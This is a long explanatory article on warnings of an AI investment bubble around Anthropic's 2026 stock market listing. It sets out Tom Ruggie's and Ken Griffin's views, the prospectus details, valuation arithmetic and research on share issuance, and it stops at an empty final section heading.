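# Warnings of an AI bubble around Anthropic's stock market listing in October 2026

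## Anthropic's listing and what is meant by a bubble

In October 2026, while the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, two American financiers warned of a bubble in AI investment. Tom Ruggie, the founder of Destiny Family Office, a Florida firm that manages money for wealthy clients, thought there was no bubble yet but expected the stock market debuts of the big AI companies to create one. *AI IPO wave will inflate a bubble, warns advisor* (Cohen, 2026) reported his remarks on 7 October. On 20 October Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, told a conference in New York that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble already, according to *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (TechSpot, 2026). Six days later Anthropic made its accounts public, and other critics took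 the losses and spending promises in them as evidence that the company was worth less than its backers hoped. Some investors who read the same accounts thought the price was defensible.

Anthropic sells the use of Claude, a family of AI models, and of Claude Code, an agent that writes software for developers. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, attributed the final share price to strong demand for these products. Business customers matter most to the argument about that price. Anthropic's investor page reported more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. To train the models and run them for these customers, Anthropic needs very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and it contracts for that capacity years ahead. The listing was partly a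 way to pay for this capacity, so people who bought the shares were helping to fund it before anyone knew how much of it customers would pay to use.

### From confidential draft to first trade

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. Advisor Perspectives' *Anthropic IPO Puts Wall Street’s Speculation Factory on Display* (2026) describes it as the final step in an established process that takes a company from private hands into the public market. Until then founders, employees and private investors hold the shares, and the best guide to their price is the last private funding round. Anthropic's was in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. (A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares; before a listing it is an estimate.)

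Anthropic began the formal process on 1 June by submitting a draft of its registration papers for confidential review by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed the public version, the Form S-1. This contains the prospectus, which describes the company's finances and risks for people who may buy its shares.

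A prospectus at this point is still a draft. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the price and the number of shares blank, and the company cautions that the information is incomplete and may change. The cover also carries a standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, nor vouched for the document's accuracy, and clearance by the SEC does not mean that it considers the price fair.

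The cover pages describe an unusual kind of share. Each ordinary (Class A) share carries one vote, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. New shareholders therefore get a claim on future profits but very little power to insist on them, and profit forecasts have to allow for that.

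The roadshow followed, in which a company and its banks present the shares to investors to find out how many they would buy and at what price. In its notice of 10 November, Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that this was well short of the $2 trillion figure circulating some weeks before. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, above the top of the range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of these and Anthropic the rest. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which made the sale lawful.

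Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Until then, Anthropic, its banks and the investors who had placed orders had determined the price. Now anyone with a brokerage account could buy or sell the shares, which closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). By then the banks had used their option to buy a further 147 million shares at the offer price, which brought the total to 1,127 million shares, or about $93.5 billion.

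### What the two warnings could rest on

Ruggie and Griffin both spoke before 26 October, so they could have read press reports but not the public prospectus. Randall (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*) gathered the main figures circulating in mid-September. According to these press reports, Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, and the company had made $517 billion of computing commitments (contracts to buy computing capacity in future years) over the eleven months to August. It was reportedly considering selling up to $100 billion in shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, though Randall's sources described the talks as preliminary.

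In mid-October, between the two warnings, Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*). Before Griffin spoke, *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that the company might spend $750 billion on additional computing power in the coming years. But outsiders could not compare any of this with the company's own accounts until the filing, which showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026.

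Ruggie and Griffin gave their warnings in October, before Anthropic disclosed its losses and commitments. This only partly weakens the warnings, because neither man was analyzing Anthropic's books. Ruggie was predicting how crowds of investors would behave once they could buy shares in famous AI companies. Griffin was talking about the businesses that pay for AI, which in his view had been "very uneven" in getting value from it. One supplier's prospectus could not have proved either of them right or wrong. For the same reason, their warnings are not verdicts on what Anthropic later disclosed. Those who drew conclusions from the disclosures made a separate case, which needs its own evidence.

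Ruggie's forecast was about a run of listings, and by October there had been one. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has also invested heavily in AI, began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June after raising $75 billion, then the largest sum raised in any listing. Dotson gave the figure as more than $86 billion. Neither account explains the difference, but an option for the banks to buy extra shares could explain it. Anthropic's banks had an option on a further 15%, and adding 15% to $75 billion gives $86.25 billion. Anthropic's sale came to $81.3 billion without the option, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) ranks it ahead of SpaceX's on that basis.

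SpaceX had shown that investors would put tens of billions of dollars into a single listing, but it was much less useful as a guide to what they should pay for an AI developer. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, noted that SpaceX, valued at $1.75 trillion in June, already had a successful launch business, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, put off its own listing until at least 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* magazine in September that a listing now would be "ill-advised". Ruggie had named both companies' debuts among those that would set off the rush. Without OpenAI, a rush in 2026 would have to come largely from Anthropic's listing.

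### Why a bubble is hard to identify in advance

A bubble is a period when prices are well above what the assets' future earnings can support, and stay there because buyers expect to sell for even more. Both parts of this definition are hard to check during the period itself.

Consider the earnings. A share is a claim on the profits that a company will make in all the years to come, and investors count a dollar of profit in ten years as worth less than a dollar today. Let E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on stand for the profit in each coming year, and r for the yearly return that investors require. The value of the company today is then:

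V = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If profit grows forever at a steady rate g, smaller than r, the sum is E₁/(r − g). An invented example shows how much the result depends on g. Suppose that investors require 10% a year and the company's price is $1.5 trillion, roughly the figure circulating for Anthropic in late October. If profit will grow at 5% a year, the company must earn $75 billion next year to be worth that price. If profit will grow at 7%, $45 billion is enough. Timing matters as much as growth. If the same $75 billion, growing at 5%, arrives five years later than planned, the company is worth only about $930 billion today. Someone who paid $1.5 trillion would have overpaid by about 60%, even though the technology worked and the customers eventually came.

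Real companies do not grow at a constant rate for ever, and the return that investors require is a matter of judgement. For a company with a long record of profits, past earnings narrow the range of plausible valuations. Anthropic had not yet made a profit when it filed, and its revenue had multiplied within a year, so a small change in assumptions could change its estimated value by hundreds of billions of dollars. CBS News quoted one comment on the first day of trading that attributed the swings in the share price partly to "wildly different opinions about how profitable the company" would be. Investors can therefore disagree about whether the shares are in a bubble without any of them having made a mistake in arithmetic.

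The other part of the definition concerns motive. A buyer who trusts the profit forecast and one who only hopes to resell at a higher price next month place the same order at the same price, so trading records cannot distinguish them. Talk of a "fear of missing out", which Ruggie expected to see, is weak evidence of the second motive, since people also hurry to buy things that are worth the money.

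A few weeks of trading in Anthropic's shares can provide only weak evidence for or against a warning of a bubble. Shares can fall because of bad news that no reasonable forecast would have included, and they can stay overpriced for years before they fall.

### Three claims under one word

When people said "bubble" in the autumn of 2026, they could mean that AI prices were already too high, that they would become too high, or that the technology itself was worth little. Coverage of the listing often did not distinguish between these meanings. *Why Anthropic's Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* (Ansari, 2026) separated two of them by asking whether AI could transform the world while investors paid too much for its promise. It clearly could, since the investor in the example above overpaid by 60% for a very profitable company.

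Griffin claimed that prices were already too high, not that the technology was worth little, though he had come close to saying so in January, when he called AI garbage at the Davos meeting. By October he was predicting "a golden era for entrepreneurs" and saying that the companies that survive such a bubble lead their markets for decades. TechSpot ran his warning under a line about businesses that pay for AI without consistently getting enough value from it. That complaint concerns what customers have managed to do with the models so far and doesn't imply a low opinion of the technology. It matters for prices because customers who get too little value may stop paying.

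Ruggie predicted a bubble in which prices would become too high, but he did not think they were too high in October: "Some people think we're in one right now. I personally don't." He thought the valuation of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was in line with its growth, and he said Anthropic would be "the most successful public company perhaps ever".

The critics of the prospectus made a narrower claim than either man did. They argued that Anthropic's price was too high for what it earned and owed. Tangermann called a market value of over $1.3 trillion staggering for a business "nowhere near profitable". Whether Anthropic is overpriced is a separate question from whether Nvidia's shares, or AI shares in general, are overpriced, and from whether Claude is useful.

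Griffin and Ruggie cannot both have been right about October. Griffin's view gave investors a reason to stay out of the November sale or demand a much lower price, while Ruggie expected the rally to last another 12 to 18 months, so investors who agreed with him could buy and plan to sell later. A deep and lasting fall in AI shares soon after the listing, with no buying frenzy beforehand, would fit Griffin's claim and count against Ruggie's.

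## Ken Griffin's view: a bubble now, with lasting companies after it

Griffin and Ruggie may have disagreed about October less than it appears from the headlines, because Griffin's claim was probably narrower than "AI is in a bubble". He made it on Tuesday 20 October at the Future of Global Markets conference in New York. Citadel Securities hosted the conference, although Bloomberg's Dani Burger conducted the interview and the English-language reports drew on Bloomberg's story. Griffin co-founded Citadel Securities, which is separate from his hedge fund, Citadel. It is a market maker, which means it stands ready to buy and sell shares throughout the day and earns the small gap between the two prices.

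Another Bloomberg journalist, Francine Lacqua, interviewed Griffin at the previous year's event, according to Citadel Securities' *A Conversation with Ken Griffin* (2025). The firm's *Future of Global Markets 2025 Conference* describes the event as a gathering of more than 300 senior people from asset managers, hedge funds, central banks and sovereign wealth funds.

### What Griffin said about a bubble

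Only two words of Griffin's famous sentence, "almost certainly", can be securely attributed to him in English. TechSpot and Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble* both quoted those words, but neither printed the whole sentence. TechSpot made investors the subject, while Hedgeweek made AI the subject.

Two Chinese accounts of the interview report a weaker claim. 龙玥's *Ken Griffin详解“AI大跌”* reports that Griffin said there was almost certainly a partial bubble at that moment. 金融界's *450亿美金AI基金深陷危机，城堡投资24小时出手接盘！* (2026), which includes a long translated transcript, summarises his view as a bubble in certain areas of the market. Translations can't give his exact words, and other Chinese outlets ran the stronger version. But the weaker claim is more likely to be what he said, because a headline writer has more reason to drop a qualification than a translator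 has to invent one.

If Griffin meant only parts of the market, he and Ruggie could both have been right about October. Some suppliers could have been overpriced while Nvidia's valuation was in line with its growth, as Ruggie believed. It would also be unclear whether Griffin counted Anthropic among the overpriced parts, because 龙玥 does not report which parts he meant. In 金融界's transcript, though, he singles out the makers of memory chips and of ceramic capacitors, small components that steady the current on a circuit board. Shortages had given these companies extremely high profit margins, and he said investors were now looking two or three years ahead and asking how long the margins could last.

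Burger had asked whether the market was repricing AI. Chip shares had just ended their longest run of losses since the global financial crisis, and some companies had postponed their listings. Griffin replied that investors were starting to do their research. He said that for several years, people who believed in the data centre boom could simply buy everything connected with it: the big technology companies, the chipmakers, and Asian parts manufacturers they might never have heard of five years before. Now investors wanted to know which of these companies would keep their profits.

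He gave them several reasons to be careful. If the supply of GPUs, the chips on which most AI models are trained and run, ever exceeds demand, the price of using them could collapse, as air fares do when planes are half empty. Investors may also have overestimated how many years each chip would earn money. And American companies were reviewing their bills from Anthropic and OpenAI to work out which tasks needed the most expensive models and which a cheap open model could handle. Griffin thought many of these companies were getting real productivity from their spending in some areas and wasting a lot of money in others.

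Much of the rest of what Griffin said was about work, and it was more hopeful. He thought AI had probably already put translators out of work, and he complained that Americans talked about retraining without doing any. Established businesses were losing their advantages over competitors, which he considered good for consumers and very good for people starting companies. He expected Citadel's investment returns to keep depending mainly on human researchers. 东方财富网's *对冲基金一哥：AI“几乎肯定”处于泡沫中* (2026) pointed out that he was not calling on investors to sell their AI shares.

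### The lesson he drew from the dot-com years

"Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble," Griffin said. He gave the example of the internet boom that ended in 2000, when investors funded business models he called fanciful. Most of the excitement passed, but Amazon and a few others came to dominate their industries.

Griffin's evidence for a bubble in October 2026 was his doubts about chips and customers. The history of earlier bubbles adds little to it, because even if every great technology brings a bubble at some point, an investor still has to work out whether the bubble has started, peaked or already burst.

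The history also offers little reassurance to people who buy at the peak. Griffin was describing the companies that survive, and a buyer does not know in advance which ones those will be. If someone puts $100 into each of ten companies at the peak and nine become worthless, the tenth has to grow tenfold just to return the original $1,000. To match a 10% annual return elsewhere, it would have to be worth about $2,600 after ten years, or 26 times its starting price. If five companies survived instead of one, they would still have to grow a little more than fivefold on average to match that return.

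A small company can grow 26-fold, but Anthropic, starting at $1.5 trillion, would have to reach about $39 trillion to do the same. So even an investor certain that Anthropic would be the Amazon of this boom could not count on it to make up for losses on many equally expensive failures. An investor who picks the winner may also sell it too soon, as Griffin did with Amazon. "I just wish I'd kept my Amazon stock in that moment," he told Burger.

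Two days before Griffin's interview, Howard Marks, co-chairman of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, said he did not think the market was in a true bubble yet, according to 澎湃新闻's *三位华尔街大佬激辩AI泡沫* (2026). He considers obliviousness to risk one sign of a bubble, but in October everyone on Wall Street was asking about bubbles. He argued that if enough people ask cautiously, investors will act with restraint.

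Griffin's remark that investors had started doing their research fits Marks's argument rather well, because people who check how long a chip will earn money are not oblivious. But worried investors can overpay too. They may suspect that a share costs too much and hold it anyway, expecting to sell before others do, and that motive keeps a bubble going. Marks's test measures investors' mood, which can improve or sour well before prices come into line with earnings.

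### The exchange about Anthropic

Burger asked Griffin whether Anthropic's reported $750 billion computing plan was in tension with its customers' efforts to cut their bills. Griffin agreed that it was and, in 龙玥's account, told Burger that the question already contained the answer. Burger attributed the figure to a *Wall Street Journal* report on Anthropic's registration filing, which was still confidential.

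To resolve this tension, Griffin said, Anthropic would have to make its models a necessity. In drug discovery, for example, he said every drug company would buy the models at any price if they really helped to cure cancer or another deadly disease, but nobody yet knew whether this would happen. The English reports reduced his answer to a general condition, that Anthropic must show its technology is essential across industries, and left out both the example and his caveat.

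The condition makes sense as far as it goes. A drug company that cannot find its next product without Claude will not switch to a cheaper model. But a supplier can be necessary without getting rich. Many businesses need air travel, yet Griffin himself called the airlines a very hard business, because spare seats drive fares down. If OpenAI or Google could offer an equally good model, drug companies would not need Anthropic's, and competition could push the price down towards what the model costs to run. To justify $750 billion of spending, Anthropic's models would have to be both necessary and hard to replace, and Griffin assumes the second in his cancer example without saying so.

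### From "garbage" to a golden age

Griffin had changed his mind about AI during the year, though less than is usually reported. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, he told a panel that AI looked impressive until you dug beneath the surface, and then "it's all garbage". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage’*, also reports his estimate that American spending on data centres could pass $500 billion in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Citadel's Ken Griffin Says AI Boom is Fueled by Hype* quotes him on the excitement that justified this spending: "Is it hype? Of course."

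By May he was telling an audience at Stanford Business School that he had gone home one Friday "fairly depressed". AI agents at Citadel were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. He was less impressed by the gains in software engineering, which he put at 15% to 25%.

He described the work behind this in a conversation that Goldman Sachs recorded on 2 June, before the summer's fall in AI shares, and published on 9 July. Citadel's researchers try to reproduce the results of academic finance papers, to see whether a pattern in past share prices still holds on new data. Each paper used to take six to eight weeks. A colleague built a system of AI agents that did the same work in two or three hours on average, according to the transcript, Goldman Sachs' *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026).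 Citadel cut no jobs as a result, because it had plenty of other problems for the researchers to work on.

In the same conversation Griffin predicted a "golden age of entrepreneurial activity" and said that companies' competitive advantages were disappearing very quickly. So the optimism that reporters noticed in October was at least four months old. His worry about supply had changed since June. In June he said that practically all the available computing power was in use all the time and that its price had risen beyond what people would have predicted two or three years earlier. In October he asked what would happen if there were too much of it. The two statements are compatible because the surplus he worried about had not yet arrived. In October he said that even five- and six-year-old GPUs still rented for very high prices.

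Griffin's doubts about what companies get from AI barely changed all year. In June he described a dinner about two years earlier where the leaders of several multinationals said AI was transforming their businesses. He asked each for an example and heard four or five impressive ones. "Not one involved AI," he said, attributing the gains to older kinds of machine learning, optimisation and digitisation. Lichtenberg cites a similar anecdote from a conference in May, with "six or seven extraordinary stories", as a sign that Griffin had been won over. If both anecdotes are about the same dinner, Griffin was making nearly the opposite point.

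In January, Griffin misjudged what the models could do, and he said so within months. That error is a reason to give some parts of the October interview more weight than others. Any estimate of what AI companies will earn in five years depends on what their models will be able to do by then, which is the kind of judgment he got wrong. He has better grounds for saying that nobody knows whether Anthropic's models will become a necessity than for being almost certain of a bubble. His complaint about uneven results has held up better, and it comes from watching companies use AI, including his own.

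### What Citadel had at stake

Griffin's businesses were making money from AI shares while he gave these opinions. The largest known case is Citadel's purchase of stocks from Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fund had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies. When their shares fell, its portfolio lost 67% of its value in July, and it had to unwind most of its $16 billion in public shares. Citadel contacted Aschenbrenner by the morning of Wednesday 29 July, and Griffin and his senior staff worked through the night on the positions. By Thursday Citadel had bought a large part of them, as Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen reported for Reuters.

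Citadel paid more than 10% below the market price, according to Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie (2026). Investors told them that news of the deal helped steady the market on the last two trading days of July. Citadel's main fund ended the month up 6% and its equities fund up 14.2%. Reuters could not establish how much of this came from the deal, but the main fund had been roughly flat before it, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026).

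In August Citadel told investors that it had already removed more than 80% of the "aggregate risk" it had taken on, partly through almost 100 block trades, which are large sales arranged privately with a few buyers. These trades came to a little over $4 billion, against an original portfolio of $16 billion. The figures do not support Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio*, which reported a sale of 80% of the positions. Citadel may have sold other shares in smaller lots, but a fund can also reduce its risk without selling, for example by betting against similar shares.

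Buying AI stocks in July was consistent with warning of a bubble in October. Explaining the purchase in the October interview, Griffin said that when traders suspect a big fund will have to sell, they sell first, and prices often recover once the threat has gone. Someone can make money from that recovery while believing that the shares are too expensive in the long run. The trade is slightly at odds with his remark that investors should look for nine other explanations for a market fall before blaming forced selling by hedge funds, since forced selling was a large part of the explanation in July and Citadel profited from it.

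It is hard to say which way these interests would have pushed him. A hedge fund can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones, and Citadel's full positions on 20 October are not public. A market maker such as Citadel Securities earns more when people trade more, so it would benefit from either heavy trading in a record listing or a panic. Esposito, writing for the firm, puts its share of daily trading by small American investors at over 35%. Fortune (2026) reported that Jane Street, a rival, had invested early in Anthropic, which gave it a clearer interest. Griffin's interests are a reason to check his claims about chips and customers against other evidence, but they do not show that he was exaggerating.

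## Tom Ruggie's view: the listings themselves will create the bubble

Like Griffin, Ruggie compared AI with the internet boom, but he thought the wildest part was still to come. In the interview of 7 October, he told Cohen that AI investments would "go gangbusters" once Anthropic and OpenAI reached the stock market. He expected "a feeding frenzy" among people afraid of missing out that would create the bubble. He predicted that the next 12 to 18 months would be among the strongest investors had seen, with some setbacks. Then he expected the bubble to burst, as the dot-com bubble had, and "a big adjustment" to follow.

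That puts the end of the rally between October 2027 and April 2028. On 17 March, Destiny Family Office (2026) quoted him in a press release as saying that a full bubble might be "a year or two away". His timing hardly changed over the next seven months, although people who predict crashes often push the date back as it approaches. But he named no price or index level, so even in 2028 people could disagree about whether he was right.

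Ruggie's prediction that Anthropic would be "the most successful public company perhaps ever" is consistent with his forecast of a crash if he meant the business, since buyers can overpay even for a very profitable company. If he meant the shares, the prediction is much harder to defend, because anyone who bought them at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would first have to hold them through the crash he expects. His plan to sell some of his clients' AI holdings suggests he meant the business.

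### How a small sale could start a rush

Ruggie did not explain in detail how the frenzy would lift prices, but a limited supply of shares could explain it. Few of Anthropic's shares were available when trading opened to everyone on 19 November. The company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026), so it sold a little over 5% of itself. The banks' option brought this to about 6%. Before SpaceX's listing, Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to offer just 4%. Most of the other shares in a new listing usually stay off the market at first because insiders sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, often about six months.

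A crowd of new buyers therefore competes for a small number of shares, and the price rises until enough owners agree to sell. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by all its shares, including those that nobody can sell yet. If Anthropic's price rises by 10%, the company is worth $150 billion more on paper, even if the buyers who pushed it up spent only a few billion. When the gain makes news, people who held back see others getting rich and buy shares in Anthropic or other AI companies. Private companies notice the high prices and hurry to list. By then many people own the shares mainly because the price has been rising, so they have little reason to keep them once it stops.

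There was little sign of this in the autumn. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day but had lost most of that gain by 21 November, when *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (Blakeley, 2026) reported a price of about $85. Blakeley also cites *Financial Times* figures showing that shares in the ten largest listings of 2026 had fallen by an average of 20.5% from the offer price. Firmus, an Australian company that rents out AI chips, wanted a valuation of $30 billion on yearly revenue of $51 million, according to *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (Scherer, 2026). Investors would probably have paid that price in a feeding frenzy, but they turned Firmus down in October and it had to abandon its listing.

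Professional investors were also cutting their holdings of technology shares. Bank of America asks fund managers each month whether they own more or less of these shares than their benchmark. In November those who owned more outnumbered those who owned less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 a month earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that this was the biggest one-month drop since 2006. A frenzy could still come in 2027, perhaps when OpenAI lists, but it would have to draw in people who had just watched others lose money on new shares.

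### Selling before the top

Based on this forecast, Ruggie wants clients who hold a private company in their portfolios to sell at least enough to recover their original investment when it goes public. If the stake has grown ten- to twentyfold, that means selling only "5 or 10% of the entire value". He then intends to sell 20%, 30% or even 40% of the AI holdings in the portfolios he manages, including the Magnificent Seven, the group of big American technology companies that Nvidia belongs to. He expects to sell too early, and he knows clients complain when prices keep climbing after a sale.

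Suppose a client has $1 million in AI shares and sells 30% of them. The client now has $300,000 in cash and $700,000 in shares. Leaving out tax and interest, the results are as follows:

| What the shares do next | Client sold nothing | Client sold 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 60% | $400,000 | $580,000 |
| Double | $2,000,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Double, then fall by 60% | $800,000 | $860,000 |
| Triple, then fall by 60% | $1,200,000 | $1,140,000 |

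The sale saves the client $180,000 if the shares fall and costs $300,000 if they double. If these were the only two possibilities, selling would improve the client's average result only if the chance of the fall were above 62.5%. Most people don't judge their savings by the average result, though. Someone about to retire may care far more about having $580,000 instead of $400,000 than about having $2 million instead of $1.7 million, and Ruggie's plan suits that person.

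Ruggie predicts a rise followed by a fall, and an early sale helps little in that case. If the shares double and then fall by 60%, selling 30% of them at the start leaves the client only $60,000 better off than not selling. Selling the same 30% at the top would have left the client with $1.16 million. An early sale helps only if the shares end up below the sale price, which with a 60% fall means they must peak at less than two and a half times that price. A stronger rally over the next 12 to 18 months would therefore weaken the case for selling at the start.

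The client can also use the cash to buy shares back cheaply, which could matter more than the sale itself. If the client spends the $300,000 after a straight fall of 60% and the shares later return to their old price, the holding will be worth $1.45 million, against $1 million for someone who never sold. Ruggie told Cohen that buying back is the harder conversation, because clients are afraid to buy after a crash.

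Ruggie's business gives him a reason to expect a strong market for new listings. InvestmentNews' *Thomas Ruggie, ChFC®, CFP®* lists several alternative investment funds and a co-investment fund among his ventures. His family office is part of an advisory firm that manages more than $1.5 billion, and a company notice from Destiny Family Office describes "a strong emphasis" on direct investments for wealthy clients. Stakes in private companies usually pay off when the company lists or another company buys it. Ruggie now offers a stake only if he can see this happening within 12 to 18 months, which is also how long he expects the rally to last.

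But he also told Cohen that the best time to buy such stakes had passed, and that his firm had fewer deals coming than a year earlier. He would be unlikely to volunteer this if he only wanted to sell more of them. His financial interest is a better reason to doubt the strong months he predicts than the crash he expects afterward.

### Why more shares could end the boom

A week after Ruggie's interview, the Boston investment firm GMO was forecasting the opposite. It expected the large supply of new shares from the same listings to burst the AI bubble within 12 to 18 months, the period in which Ruggie expected the rally. Inker and Pease (2026) made this argument to GMO's clients in *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, and Ben Inker, who helps run the firm's asset allocation, explained it on a podcast. 龙玥 summarised both on 15 October in *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，将共同引爆这轮AI泡沫*.

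Inker noted that for decades American companies bought more of their own shares than they issued, which reduced the supply by about 1% a year and gave the market a steady buyer. He estimated that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would now add between 6% and 7.5% of the value of the whole US market in about twelve months, once insiders were free to sell. In 1999 and 2000 the figure was between 2.5% and 4%, and no earlier year had gone above 4%. Investors who want the new shares must sell others to pay for them, which pushes down prices across the market.

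He also estimated the damage from past years, when each extra 1% of new shares went with a market return about 4 percentage points lower that year. An extra 6% of new shares would therefore mean a return 24 points below normal. If a normal year's return is about 6%, the market would fall by 18%, a figure he mentions. He expects a fall of 35% to 50% only if there is also a glut of computing power.

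The money investors pay for new shares stays in circulation. Anthropic spends it on computing, and early investors who sell can put their cash into something else. Prices come under pressure because someone has to own hundreds of billions of dollars more in AI shares, and people who already own plenty will want a lower price before they buy more.

Inker's numbers are less reliable than his argument. In January, *GMO's Top Market Predictions for 2026* (Hancock, Inker and colleagues, 2026) gave a different rule, that prices eventually fall by about 7.5% for each 1% of new shares. For 6% of new shares, that rule gives 45% and his other rule gives 24 points, though the first may describe the long run and the second a single year. Both rules also extrapolate well beyond the historical record. Inker's estimate of the supply also includes OpenAI, which had already postponed its listing until at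 least 2027.

The estimate also depends heavily on which shares count as new supply. Lichtenberg's figures, which come from the fund manager Owen Lamont, imply that the US market is worth about $77 trillion. Anthropic's sale of $93.5 billion was about 0.12% of that, and by Inker's rule it would take only half a percentage point off the market. To reach 6%, Inker has to count nearly every share in all three companies.

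Goldman Sachs strategists instead estimated how many shares would become available for trading. According to Fortune, they found that when a large company first lists less than 10% of its shares, about 46% are usually available a year later. From this they expected about $1 trillion of new supply by 2027, or 1.3% of the market, which implies a loss of about 5 points by Inker's rule. Inker's larger count would still be the right one if his historical figures also included each newly listed company at its full value. His wording in January, "increase in market cap through IPOs", suggests that they did.

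If Anthropic followed the usual pattern, about $600 billion more of its shares would come onto the market by late 2027, over six times what it sold in November. SpaceX is releasing its insiders' shares in stages, which Inker takes as a sign that its managers were worried about how many shares the market could absorb.

The disagreement between Ruggie and GMO may mostly be about timing. In January Inker said that the market might rise at first after the big listings, then struggle as more holders became able to sell. Ruggie expects a similar sequence, but he thinks the rally will last 12 to 18 months, while lock-ups often end after about six months. For the rally to last that long, demand would have to keep growing while insiders sold. GMO also has a financial interest, since one of its funds bets against the most expensive growth stocks and would gain if they fell.

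### What heavy share sales have meant in the past

A wave of new shares can also be bad news even if it doesn't itself push prices down. On 21 November, The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) treated the surge in new shares as a possible sign that markets were already overpriced. Managers know their companies better than outsiders do and prefer to sell shares when the price is high.

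Economists have tested this idea on a long stretch of American history. In 2000, Baker and Wurgler, in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, looked at how companies raised money between 1928 and 1997. If e is the value of new shares issued in a year and d the value of new debt, their measure is:

S = e/(e + d)

The stock market tended to do badly soon after S was high. The pattern held in both halves of the period, and sometimes S predicted a clear loss. That is hard to explain if prices are always reasonable, because nobody should want to own shares that are likely to lose money. Baker and Wurgler concluded that companies were timing the market.

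Critics answered that the pattern could be an illusion. If prices move at random and companies issue more shares whenever prices are high, share sales will grow as the market rises and shrink once it falls. In hindsight, the biggest sales will have come just before the falls, even though no manager predicted the falls. Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2006), in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables*, used simulations to measure how large this effect could be and found it much too small to explain the results. Economists still disagree about whether such measures can predict returns outside the years used to find the pattern.

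The research supports Ruggie's critics only indirectly. S compares new shares with new debt, and AI companies were also borrowing heavily in 2026, so a record year for share sales need not mean a high S. Baker and Wurgler's explanation also differs from GMO's. If companies sell shares because prices are already too high, spreading the sales over several years would not prevent a fall.

Lamont, a former finance professor who works at Acadian Asset Management, changed his mind about the bubble mainly because of share sales. In January he told *Fortune* that there was no AI bubble, since companies were still buying back their own shares. In November he said there was a 70% chance that the US market was already in one. By his count, over the previous year American companies had issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back. But without SpaceX, which his method counts at its full value,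 the figure was $192 billion.

Even that smaller number comes from very few companies. Lamont found that the Magnificent Seven alone had issued $276 billion more in shares than they bought back, which implies that the rest of the market, excluding SpaceX, bought back about $84 billion more than it issued. Several of the seven are paying for huge data centres, and a company that needs cash for construction may sell shares even if they aren't overpriced. Lamont told *Fortune* that companies could be selling both because shares were overpriced and because they needed the money.

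The calmer view came mostly from banks. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* predicted earlier in the year that buybacks would slightly exceed new shares in 2026. Lamont's count for the year to mid-November showed new shares exceeding buybacks, even without SpaceX. In an interview published by Goldman Sachs (2026), the bank's strategist Ben Snider called the rise in listings a return to normal. Goldman was one of the two lead banks on Anthropic's sale, according to Blakeley, so it had a reason to be reassuring. But Snider's main evidence, that there were almost 400 listings in 1999 and more than 250 in 2021, is easy to check. He thought 2026 was nowhere near that level of excitement.

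Before he calls it a bubble without hesitation, Lamont wants to see something similar, including a successful Anthropic listing followed by hundreds of smaller ones, perhaps five a week. Ruggie said how long the rally should last but not how to recognise the frenzy, so a count of listings would also be a good test of his forecast. If he is right, the count should climb towards the 2021 level during 2027.

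### Who is left with the shares

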